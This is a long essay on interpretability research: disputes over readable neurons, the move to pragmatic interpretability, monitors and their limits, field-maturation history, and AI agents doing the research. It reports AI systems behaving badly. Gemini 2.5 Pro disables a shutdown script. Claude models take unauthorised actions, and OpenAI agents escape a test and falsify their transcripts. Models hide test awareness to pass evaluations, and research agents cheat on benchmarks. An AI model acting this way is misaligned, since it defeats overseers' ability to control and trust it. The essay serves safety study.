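These tests are better than looking at the strongest examples, because the descriptions could have failed them. But random text makes an easy comparison. The paper discusses a neuron for Colorado, and almost any description of it would distinguish a passage about Denver from a random one. Using passages about Utah and Wyoming instead would test whether the description is precise.

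The 2.9 per cent is also an average. If the loss was originally 2.0 on every token, it rose by an average of 0.058. It might have risen slightly on every token, or it might have risen from 2.0 to 7.8 on one token in 100 and stayed the same on the rest. On that one token, the probability the model gives to the correct answer would fall from 14 per cent ($e^{-2.0}$) to 0.04 per cent ($e^{-7.8}$). Safety researchers worry most about rare behaviour, so they need to know how the increase is distributed across tokens.

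The most detailed numerical objection came from a pseudonymous group. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire had left one expert, which processes every token, untouched. Counting its neurons, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. The group then measured how many neurons 23 open models need in order to stay within the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs for each token grows by a factor of about

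$$36 \times \frac{21.5}{37.9} \approx 20$$

from roughly 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the other three families of ordinary models without experts, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4.

This suggests that a full explanation of a large model would be very long, but it does not show that individual neurons cannot be interpreted. The group plans a separate study to test Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

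testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on nonsense, on patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, or on attempts to trick it into misbehaving. The post suggests checking whether an explanation predicts behaviour any better than simply reading the prompt does.

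Established researchers objected more to the size of the claim than to the measurements. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thought it stretched the word "readable" too far.

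Research from outside Goodfire also gave it some support. Shone and Dunlap, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the Bible and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, and in both cases it promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still do unrelated jobs at different times.

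Both sides may be partly right, each about a different part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to overlap in the residual stream, the channel that carries information from layer to layer, but not in the neurons. If so, readable neurons would be compatible with much of the older evidence for superposition.

The field has no agreed way to settle the dispute. In 2023 Anthropic's judge gave the median neuron 0 out of 14, and in 2026 Cammarata found a main job for 90 per cent of neuron poles. The two studies used different models, tools and definitions, so nobody can say how much of the change is real. Hilton's 0.01 per cent measures something different from either. The critics at inneratom-ai adopted Goodfire's limit of 2.9 per cent, so their results can be compared directly with Goodfire's, but only on how many neurons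 a model needs.

For a fair contest, both sides would need to accept the rules before seeing any results. They could agree on what counts as one job, then have independent judges label a random sample of neurons, sparse autoencoder features and random directions without knowing which was which. Each method's descriptions would have to predict what happens when researchers alter the network as it processes difficult text, including text that triggers a planted behaviour. The experiment would be affordable on an open model. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and some of its critics have spent years on rival methods, so someone else should run it.

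## Whether safety work can wait for a mature science

Researchers may need years to settle disputes like the one over neurons, and some people who build AI expect to need the answers sooner. Between 2025 and 2026, the interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic stopped treating a full account of a network's mechanisms as their main goal. They now apply partial understanding to particular safety problems, an approach DeepMind's team calls pragmatic interpretability. Researchers who still want the full account call their approach ambitious. Barez and colleagues list both approaches among six orientations in the field, along with studying how networks develop during training and getting AI to do the research.

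### The deadlines

In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that people can't stop AI's progress but can steer it, and that one way to steer it is to understand how models work before they become overwhelmingly powerful. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Without a figure for "reliably" or "most", it will be hard to say whether the company has succeeded.

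In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading.

Surveyed forecasters give much later dates, but for a different event. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. A model could become dangerous long before it reaches that level, so these dates are weak evidence that safety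 researchers have twenty years.

### Google DeepMind's change of plan

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why DeepMind's team had given up on reverse-engineering whole networks. Near-complete explanations still seemed far out of reach, and partial ones had already proved useful. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had once hoped for much more, but he told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the most ambitious version of the project was probably dead.

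Models had also become capable enough to show worrying behaviour that researchers could study directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that a year earlier nobody could have run experiments on a model that was good at noticing when it was being tested.

The team had also learned from its work on sparse autoencoders. In the first half of 2024 it tried to make them reconstruct a model's activity more accurately while using few features. The reconstructions improved, but nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. The researchers learned far more once they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks against simpler methods, which often performed better.

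They now recommend starting from a goal that matters for safety, which they call a North Star, and choosing a proxy task that researchers can measure on today's models and that tracks progress towards the goal. They check the task by asking whether success on it would convince them that they were closer to the goal. For example, if the goal is to catch a model that deceives people strategically, a lie detector could score well on a test by spotting models that write "I should lie now" and still miss every model that is more careful. Researchers therefore have to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without bringing them closer to the goal.

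The main example is work that Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. But Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. The team wanted to find out how it would behave if it thought the situation was real.

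Nanda describes the method as very simple. A researcher records the model's activations on a prompt that says it is in a test, and again on a prompt that says it is talking to a real user. Subtracting one list from the other gives a steering vector, $v$, which she then removes from the model's activations, $a$, while it takes the safety tests:

$$v = a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{user}}, \qquad a_{\text{new}} = a - \alpha v$$

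The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose there are only two activations, with values (3, 1) on the test prompt and (1, 1) on the user prompt, so $v$ is (2, 0). If $\alpha$ is 1 and the activations during a safety test are (2.5, 4), they become (0.5, 4), so only the activation that differed between the two prompts changes.

With the vector removed, Sonnet misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The true rate may be higher, because the method only partly suppressed Sonnet's awareness of being tested. But some of the misbehaviour may have come simply from disturbing the model. A control with random vectors of the same size would test this. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple subtraction, though researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts like this one.

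### Anthropic's change of plan

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December. His team had long aimed for a complete account of a network's mechanisms, but this had proved difficult to reach. Over the previous year, the team had moved towards research that it expected to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic research on how models think and generalise.

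One reason not to wait is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety teams read this chain of thought for signs of trouble. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

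Anthropic also had real incidents to explain. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, because an outside contractor's test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. In a fourth case, the AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic blamed its own security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. People investigating such incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

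Some of the new tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a list of activations and writes a description of it. The other is trained to rebuild the list from the description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, the training rewards accurate reconstruction. If the description leaves out something important, the second copy cannot recover it. But the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so researchers have to check them by other methods.

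Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reports that on 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool's descriptions suggested in more than 5 per cent of cases that the model thought it was being tested. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this in its written output. The tool's descriptions suggested the same in about 4 per cent of ordinary conversations, presumably false alarms, so a score just above 5 per cent means little. The scores also changed as predicted when researchers made the tests more realistic or steered the model's awareness directly, which is better evidence.

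Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind for its models in production. Lindsey's team says the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The case for complete understanding

A commenter on DeepMind's post thought its way of choosing projects would steer people away from important discoveries. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. The commenter also feared that a new generation of safety researchers would give up on understanding intelligence before learning that anyone had tried.

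Partial tools may also fail on the cases that matter most. Suppose a model does something disastrous in one conversation out of 50,000. The chance that it passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a single failure is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{50{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx e^{-0.2} \approx 82\%$$

Yet with a million conversations a day, it would fail about 20 times a day. More tests would help only if the model behaved the same way in tests as in use. If a model is trying to avoid detection, researchers might also see its worst behaviour only after a monitor has missed it.

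A complete explanation might let researchers estimate the chance of such failures before one happens. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is pursuing this. ARC treats an explanation of a network as an estimate of its performance, deduced from its weights rather than by simply running it on many examples. If a network has to choose one of ten answers, a crude estimate is that it will be right 10 per cent of the time. Understanding the network better should bring the estimate closer to its real accuracy. ARC tries to make these estimates at least as accurate as those it gets by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computing.

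This has been extremely hard even for tiny networks. One of ARC's networks, which has 432 weights, takes in ten numbers and outputs the position of the second largest. ARC put substantial effort into this network but could not fully explain it. The largest network the group thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

Hilton argues that ambitious researchers have spent too much time partly explaining enormous models and too little fully explaining slightly complicated ones. His results also support the opposing view, since people who cannot explain 432 weights are unlikely to explain billions within three years. But ARC's standard for an explanation is unusually strict, and researchers with a looser one have reached more hopeful conclusions. Cammarata retrained a well-known image network with improvements that engineers have since adopted, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent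 of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He calls it the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. But knowing what each neuron responds to would not be enough to calculate how often the network fails.

Another objection is that judging all research by practical results will gradually push understanding aside. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* points out that tools for studying internals take a lot of resources to use but must compete with methods that only examine a model's output. The research that survives may be whatever wins these comparisons, even if it explains nothing. The post cites natural language autoencoders as an example because nobody can trace which part of a model's internal activity led to a description, and the description can include invented details.

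Funding makes the change of priorities more serious. Fellows and professors on short grants cannot easily start a ten-year project. A rich company could pay for one, but DeepMind and Anthropic both changed course within a few years, so large employers are not especially patient funders. Their withdrawal might end such work if nobody else could afford it, but ARC's networks are small enough to run on a laptop. Work like this needs long-term salaries more than expensive computers, and foundations or governments could pay those salaries.

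### The pragmatists' reply

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and his colleagues accept that the biggest discoveries may come from undirected research and that some of the field should continue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They think the field already does too much of this work, because many researchers find it the most appealing. They would gladly adopt a method from ambitious research if it did better on an important proxy task.

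DeepMind's team lets researchers explore an interesting model freely, but aims to check after two weeks whether the work shows signs of leading somewhere. The researcher can then continue or try another approach to the same problem. Lindsey's team has worked more loosely, exploring until it understands what is going on and using a measurable task mainly as a final check. The DeepMind researchers consider his team unusually good at this and doubt that most people could safely copy its approach.

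The pragmatists' best argument is that a tool can be useful without being reliable on its own, as long as it makes different mistakes from the other tools. Suppose a monitor that reads written reasoning misses 20 per cent of dangerous actions, and one that reads internal activity misses 50 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss only

$$0.2 \times 0.5 = 10\%$$

If a second monitor misses everything the first one misses, adding it catches nothing new. Researchers can measure this overlap on planted cases today, but they can't be sure it will be the same for a model trying to evade both monitors.

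Short deadlines favour pragmatic work less clearly than they seem to. Imagine that tools ready next year would remove 5 per cent of the total risk, and that a mature science would take 15 years but remove half of whatever risk was still ahead. If a fraction $q$ of the risk comes after those 15 years, the science removes $0.5q$ of the total. It is the better investment whenever

$$0.5\,q > 0.05, \qquad \text{or } q > 0.1$$

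Someone who expects most of the danger within three years could still think that more than a tenth of it lies beyond 15. But if a mature science would remove only a tenth of the later risk, $q$ would have to be above one half. The two camps may therefore disagree as much about how useful complete understanding would be as about when the danger will arrive. The numbers here are invented, and the calculation leaves out the option for funders to pay for both.

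### Finding a problem

How mature the science has to be depends on what safety researchers want to do with it. It can be least mature when they are looking for problems, because they can check each lead another way. Investigators in the Opus 4.6 audit wanted to know why the model sometimes answered in Russian without being asked to. Descriptions of its activity led them to badly formatted training data, which they could then examine directly.

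Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested this use on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents with the new tool did better than agents without it, and could find the problem without access to the model's training data. The human teams who investigated a similar model in 2025 relied partly on such data, so the agents' success is stronger evidence that studying internals helped.

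### Explaining an incident

An explanation requires stronger evidence because it has to rule out the alternatives. DeepMind's team studied a case in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes appeared to resist shutdown. While solving a series of maths problems, the model learned that the computer would shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being asked to allow the shutdown.

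The researchers first read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about which instruction mattered more. To test this, they told it that the shutdown took absolute priority, and it then complied every time. They had planned to use more elaborate methods if necessary, but never had to examine the model's internals.

Investigators had less to work with after a more serious incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that two safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked for ways to edit these transcripts, and METR found that they had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of those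 it evaluated. METR could not query the main model, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one.

Anthropic could study its own models in more detail after its incidents, but in its September 2026 assessment it could not identify a single root cause. It found that biased reasoning had become less common across successive models and suggested that changes to their training environments were responsible.

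Researchers can get better at finding out why a model behaved as it did without a complete theory of networks. They need companies to keep a copy of the exact model that produced the behaviour, along with records that the model cannot alter, and they need agreed ways to test whether a suspected cause changes the behaviour. Companies could start keeping the copies and records now, but better tests depend on experimental standards that the field is still developing.

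### Certifying that no problem exists

To certify that a model has no dangerous tendencies, researchers would have to rule out faults they have never seen, in situations they have not tried. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks before release did not detect misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a faulty hacking exercise that the model cannot solve within the rules. These tests may catch the same fault again, but they provide little evidence about other faults.

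Researchers could certify something narrower much sooner. Negotiators asked seismologists how reliably a network could identify events above a stated size, so seismologists never had to show that a country had set off no explosions at all. A safety team could similarly try to show that a monitor catches 95 per cent of planted deceptions of several specified kinds, with a known rate of false alarms. Other laboratories would have to repeat the result, and a regulator should remember that planted faults may be easier to detect than real ones.

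Nanda no longer expects researchers to understand a whole model well enough to be certain it contains no deception. Such a guarantee would need something close to the explanations ARC is trying to produce, but for models with billions of weights instead of 32.

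## How long fields take to mature, and what could shorten it

Nobody knows how long it will take to get from explaining 32 weights to explaining billions, but the histories of other fields give a rough idea of how long new research takes to become established. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied when ten academic fields that aimed to develop a technology became self-sustaining, meaning that they no longer depended on one small group of funders or researchers. Eight of the ten became self-sustaining, in a median of 18 years.

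### Ten fields and 29 factors

The eight were AI, clean meat (meat grown from cells instead of animals), DNA nanotechnology, fusion power, genetic circuits, quantum computing, RNA vaccines and solid-state batteries. The other two were atomically precise manufacturing, another name for Drexler's goal, and Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, a programme to develop treatments for ageing.

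Snodin and Kinniment counted from the year somebody first deliberately worked on the technology. The eight fields took 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years. Genetic circuits was the fastest and clean meat the slowest. The two unsuccessful fields had been going for 31 and 40 years.

Quantum computing is a good example of a field becoming independent. In 1993 a few theorists worked on it, mostly with money meant for basic physics, and the subject could have faded away. In 1994 Peter Shor discovered an algorithm that would let a quantum computer break widely used codes. By 1996 physicists had built a first quantum logic gate and the American government was asking for research proposals, so Snodin and Kinniment dated the field's independence to that year.

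They also listed 29 factors that might help a field and marked each one as on or off for every year, in most cases from 1920 to 2020. Most of the eight successful fields acquired the following in the 20 years before they became self-sustaining:

- funding of at least about $2 million a year, in 2021 dollars, from sources that accepted a high risk of failure
- practical designs, practical work and early prototypes
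- a network of at least five or so researchers in regular contact
- a high-profile paper
- a sense that progress was possible and would matter
- powerful people who wanted the technology

In five of the eight fields, better fabrication techniques had arrived about 10 to 25 years beforehand. Fields became self-sustaining without several things that founders often work hard to get: a prestigious advocate, competition between countries, an idea that easily caught the public's imagination, or a government that considered the subject important. Any of these may still have helped.

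The two unsuccessful fields had no prototypes and faced opposition from mainstream scientists, while the other eight had prototypes and faced no such opposition when they became self-sustaining. Both unsuccessful fields had received risk-tolerant funding for a decade or more, so money does not explain the difference. The study of network internals looks more like the successful fields in both respects. Its researchers have working tools, and their quarrels with language researchers were far milder than the cryobiologists' campaign against cryonics.

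### From 18 years to a date

Barez and colleagues trace modern efforts to understand networks to the 2014 study of AlexNet, and the foundations of mechanistic interpretability to work that includes the 2020 Circuits articles. Either year could serve as the start:

| Time to become self-sustaining | Counting from 2014 | Counting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years (fastest field) | 2019 | 2025 |
| 16 years (next fastest) | 2030 | 2036 |
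| 18 years (median of the eight) | 2032 | 2038 |
| 26 years | 2040 | 2046 |
| 63 years (slowest) | 2077 | 2083 |

The median of 18 years is too optimistic an estimate for the study of network internals. It leaves out the two fields that never succeeded, and it includes genetic circuits, which took only five years. The study of network internals has already gone longer than that without becoming self-sustaining. Among the nine fields that took more than five years, the median was 26 years, which would put maturity in 2040 if the field began in 2014, or in 2046 if it began in 2020.

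The starting year matters as much as the median. If we counted from 1986, when Hinton examined what individual units had learned, the field would already be 40 years old, the same age as the older of the two failures.

These dates are not forecasts. Ten fields is a very small sample, and Snodin thinks he and Kinniment may have noticed the two failures because they knew people interested in futuristic technology. A field that ended after three years would have left few records for them to find. They usually spent only 10 to 20 hours on each field, relying mostly on Wikipedia and web searches.

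The same person also judged both a field's factors and the year it became self-sustaining, and could unconsciously have chosen a year in which several factors appeared. Snodin found some sign of this, since the number of factors present in a given year predicted suspiciously well whether that same year was judged the turning point. But a real event such as Shor's discovery can change several factors at once, so the pattern does not prove bias.

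It is also unclear how well technology fields compare with a science whose main goal is explanation. Battery researchers know what a prototype is. In interpretability, a monitor that catches some bad behaviour might count as one, but it could work without anyone understanding the model.

A field can sustain itself without being reliable or close to its goal. Fusion is one of the eight successes but has not yet produced usable power. Genetic toxicologists had societies, journals and a legal market for their tests by 1976, eleven years before Tennant's group showed how many carcinogens the Ames test missed. A commenter on Snodin's post added that a field could meet Snodin's definition even if several companies funded it generously to avoid regulation. This is a concern for research on network internals, since AI companies probably pay for most of it.

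### Ordinary methods and a lucky vacuum

If fields usually take decades to mature, funders may want to speed them up. Luke Muehlhauser's case studies for Open Philanthropy suggest starting with the obvious methods. He found that founders and funders had already tried most of them, including workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that they often work.

His most thorough example is bioethics. American doctors had long been the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Heart transplants raised new questions in the 1960s, and scandals raised more. One was the Tuskegee study, exposed in 1972, in which government doctors had left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors did not want to spend time on these questions, so theologians and philosophers took them up.

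Philanthropists paid for places where scholars could work on bioethics full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial early money to the Hastings Center, which started the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on the field from the late 1960s through the 1970s. That is very roughly $80 million to $160 million in today's dollars, less than Goodfire has raised from investors.

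In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did. Teachers needed a textbook, and two early members of the Kennedy Institute had written one, so a generation of doctors learned the bioethicists' principles.

Muehlhauser thinks the funders were lucky as well as sensible. He quotes the historian Robert Baker, who argues that the American Medical Association had left ethical questions to each doctor's conscience, which gave outsiders room to become the experts. European medical societies kept control of the subject, and bioethicists there remained less important. The same funding would probably have achieved less in Europe.

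Something similar could happen with AI. If governments decide to regulate what goes on inside models, they will look for experts, and whoever has a method and a textbook ready may set the rules for decades. But bioethicists were able to gain authority without making testable predictions. People who certify an AI system, however, need to be right about it, and workshops and professorships do not guarantee that.

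### The cases side by side

Here are the historical cases beside the study of network internals, with nanotechnology and cryonics together:

| | Molecular biology | Seismology | Genetic toxicology | Cognitive science | Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics | Network internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main patron | Rockefeller Foundation, then governments | US Department of Defense | Federal laboratories and agencies, then companies that needed tests | Sloan Foundation for a few years, then universities | No large, lasting patron | AI companies, investors and a few philanthropists |
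| Shared object of study | Seven phages and one bacterium | Earthquakes and test explosions | A few strains of *Salmonella* | The mind, with no agreed way to study it | Theoretical designs; frozen patients | Open models, but no agreed set |
| Standard instrument or test | Counting clear spots on a dish | Identical seismographs at about 125 stations | Ames test | None | None | None with general support since sparse autoencoders lost favour |
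| Ground truth | Controls and exact repeats, but no answers known in advance | Explosions at known places and depths | Two-year studies of rats and mice | Human behaviour, which several theories could explain | Almost none | Planted contents, mostly in small or specially trained networks |
| Training route | Summer course, then doctorates | Existing university departments | Workshops and week-long courses | Degrees without a common curriculum | No regular route | Short courses, fellowships and computer science doctorates |
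| Relations with adjacent scientists | Physicists and chemists joined | Physicists helped, but governments' interests divided experts | Toxicologists and companies took part | Psychologists came to dominate | Hostile | Once cool, now mostly friendly |
| Outside deadline | None | Test-ban talks from 1958 | None fixed | None | None | AI's rapid progress |

Seismology is the only historical case with a real deadline, and it improved the fastest. Less than five years after the Berkner panel first met, Brune's group published a convincing way to tell most explosions from earthquakes. The method still came too late to influence much of the treaty negotiation, even though seismologists had started with observatories, journals and university posts. Researchers studying network internals should not expect money alone to let them go faster.

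Seismologists also had a much narrower question to answer. Their patron wanted to know whether a particular event was an explosion, whereas AI developers ask interpretability researchers to find problems, explain incidents and rule out dangers nobody has described. A funder could speed up the work by choosing one narrower question, such as whether a monitor can detect a specified kind of deception.

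Researchers found their mistakes much faster when they could check their results against known answers. The Gnome explosion exposed errors in seismologists' estimates of location and depth because they knew exactly where the bomb was. Drexler and Smalley could argue for years because nobody had built an assembler. Genetic toxicologists could check the Ames test against animal studies, but at first they did so mostly for chemicals that the test was likely to get right. Researchers who plant secrets in networks are most like the genetic toxicologists, since they can check their answers but may be choosing easy cases.

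The length of funding also mattered. Weaver's programme ran for 18 years, while the Sloan Foundation's money for cognitive science produced several good years of seminars before it ended. Nobody then paid cognitive scientists to keep working on common standards, though that cannot be the only reason they never agreed on any, because many of them did not want a single science.

### Cheap experiments on a changing object

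The study of network internals has an advantage none of the historical fields had. Nothing in a network is hidden, as Simon and colleagues point out, so experiments are unusually easy to design and repeat. A seismologist had to wait for an earthquake or ask a government to set off an explosion. A toxicologist testing whether a chemical caused tumours had to study many rats for two years. Someone with an open model can run it twice on the same sentence, changing one unit the second time, and see the result in seconds.

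Experiments that are easy to run help a field mature faster only when researchers choose the right ones. When researchers took up sparse autoencoders, they had complete access to small networks, but it still took about two years for comparisons with simple probes to change many minds. The delay came from the choice of tests, so faster computers would not have removed it.

Language models also keep changing as researchers study them. Biologists could keep building on old results because *Escherichia coli* was much the same in 1965 as in 1944. Lindsey reported that newer language models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A monitor that worked on one generation may therefore fail on the next. Barez and colleagues say regulators should re-evaluate earlier analyses whenever developers train a model further.

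Outside researchers also cannot inspect the internals of the strongest models. Barez and colleagues note that copies saved during training, which could show when deceptive behavior developed, are hard to get.

### AI systems as interpretability researchers

AI systems can now do some of the research. According to Goodfire's *you and your research agent*, every researcher and engineer at the company uses AI tools daily. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose competing explanations of a feature and test them on new prompts. The system's explanations were better than those a language model wrote in a single attempt.

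In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) measured how often such agents are right, using 84 circuits in small networks trained to carry out known programs. The circuits had 163 components, and the programs supplied the correct role of each. An agent observed a component, proposed what it did, wrote code to test the proposal, and tried again if the test failed.

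The best agent at labelling components got 79 per cent right, and the best at describing whole tasks got 83 per cent right. These figures slightly overstate how well the agents did, because there were only five labels and an agent that always chose the most common one would have scored 44 per cent. When judges scored the agents' written descriptions of components from 0 to 1, the best average was 0.59. The stronger agents usually proposed sensible explanations but had trouble testing them. With GPT-5.4, only 52 per cent of attempts to run code succeeded.

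Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, gave agents a different job. Each agent received a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder. Ten agents tried 20 such tasks, and Tan and colleagues compared their choices with features that human experts had selected:

| | Best agent | Experts' features |
|---|---|---|
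| Overall score | 65.8 | 85.6 |
| Telling the concept apart from similar text | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |

The steering score depends on how much the model expresses the concept when researchers strengthen the feature. A judge rates this from 0 to 4. If $T$ is the average rating with the feature strengthened and $C$ is the higher of two controls (the unchanged model, and a random change of the same size), the score is

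$$100 \times \frac{T - C}{4}$$

or zero if $C$ is higher than $T$. With ratings of 2.0 and 0.8, for example, the score is 30. The agents were therefore good at finding features that are active at the right times but much worse at finding ones that strongly affect what the model writes. They also often misread their own measurements.

These gaps may close soon. In Tan and colleagues' test, agents built on generally more capable models tended to score higher, and neither study included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Mythos 5.2. But the agents' answers will become harder to check as they move on to circuits that nobody has explained.

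Comparing an interpretability agent's explanations with published human work is not a safe way to evaluate them, because the underlying model may remember or guess the published answer. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of six circuits that people had already studied. The agent seemed competitive with human experts. But when they asked Claude about one of the circuits without letting it run experiments, it listed individual components and their roles from memory. Claude could also guess something close to the published explanation of another circuit.

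Some of the human answers were doubtful too. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages, the component gave that position the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. They propose a test that needs no human answer. If two components supposedly do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

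AI agents have made clearer progress in alignment research, where they can use public benchmarks to check whether an idea works. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to reduce problems such as deception and flattery in small models. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one processor. For seven of the problems, the study also collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

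The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them cost

$$5 \times 6.4 \times \$4 = \$128$$

plus the processors, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people could not see results and revise their ideas, and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. They also detected cheating in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, including agents that secretly used benchmark data. That figure cannot include any cheating they missed.

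### Checking the output

If AI agents can produce hundreds of findings, someone has to check which are true. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and 10 by people. More than 90 per cent had at least one problem that affected reproducibility, and 80 per cent had a coherence problem, such as a conclusion the results did not support. Some faults were minor, such as a missing software package, but others affected the findings. One agent reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, but repeating the work gave 0.72, because the agent had used only some of the examples.

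A person took 2.2 hours on average to check one piece of research, so checking a thousand would take 2,200 hours, more than a full working year. Bai and colleagues therefore built a checking agent that reads the report, runs the code and tries the finding on new data. It caught 67 of the 87 problems that people had found, plus 51 that they had missed. When it couldn't run the code, its agreement with the human checkers fell from above 80 per cent to about 45 per cent. Only three people did the human checking, all of them co-authors, so another group should repeat the study.

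How much AI shortens the path to a mature science depends largely on this checking. Suppose that $T$ years of work remain, that checking takes up a fraction $c$ of it, and that AI makes everything else $k$ times faster. The new total is

$$T\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right)$$

Suppose the science of network internals would take 14 years to mature, which means 2040, and AI does everything except checking $k = 10$ times faster. The total falls to 7.7 years if checking is half the work, and to 3.9 years if it is a fifth. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the time people need to train students and learn to trust a method. But if checking is half the work, AI could at most halve the total, even if it did everything else instantly.

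A further risk of using AI to check AI is that a single model may repeat the same mistake across every feature it describes, whereas human investigators make somewhat different mistakes from one another. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing explanations from different models, planting deceptive mechanisms to see whether they mislead the system, and having human experts review a random sample of, say, 5 per cent.

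The sample would be good for estimating how often the system is wrong overall. It would be much less useful for finding a few dangerous mistakes. If ten explanations out of 10,000 are dangerously wrong, the chance that a 5 per cent sample includes at least one is about

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

Reviewers should therefore also examine every explanation on which an important safety decision depends.

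### Measures that the cases support

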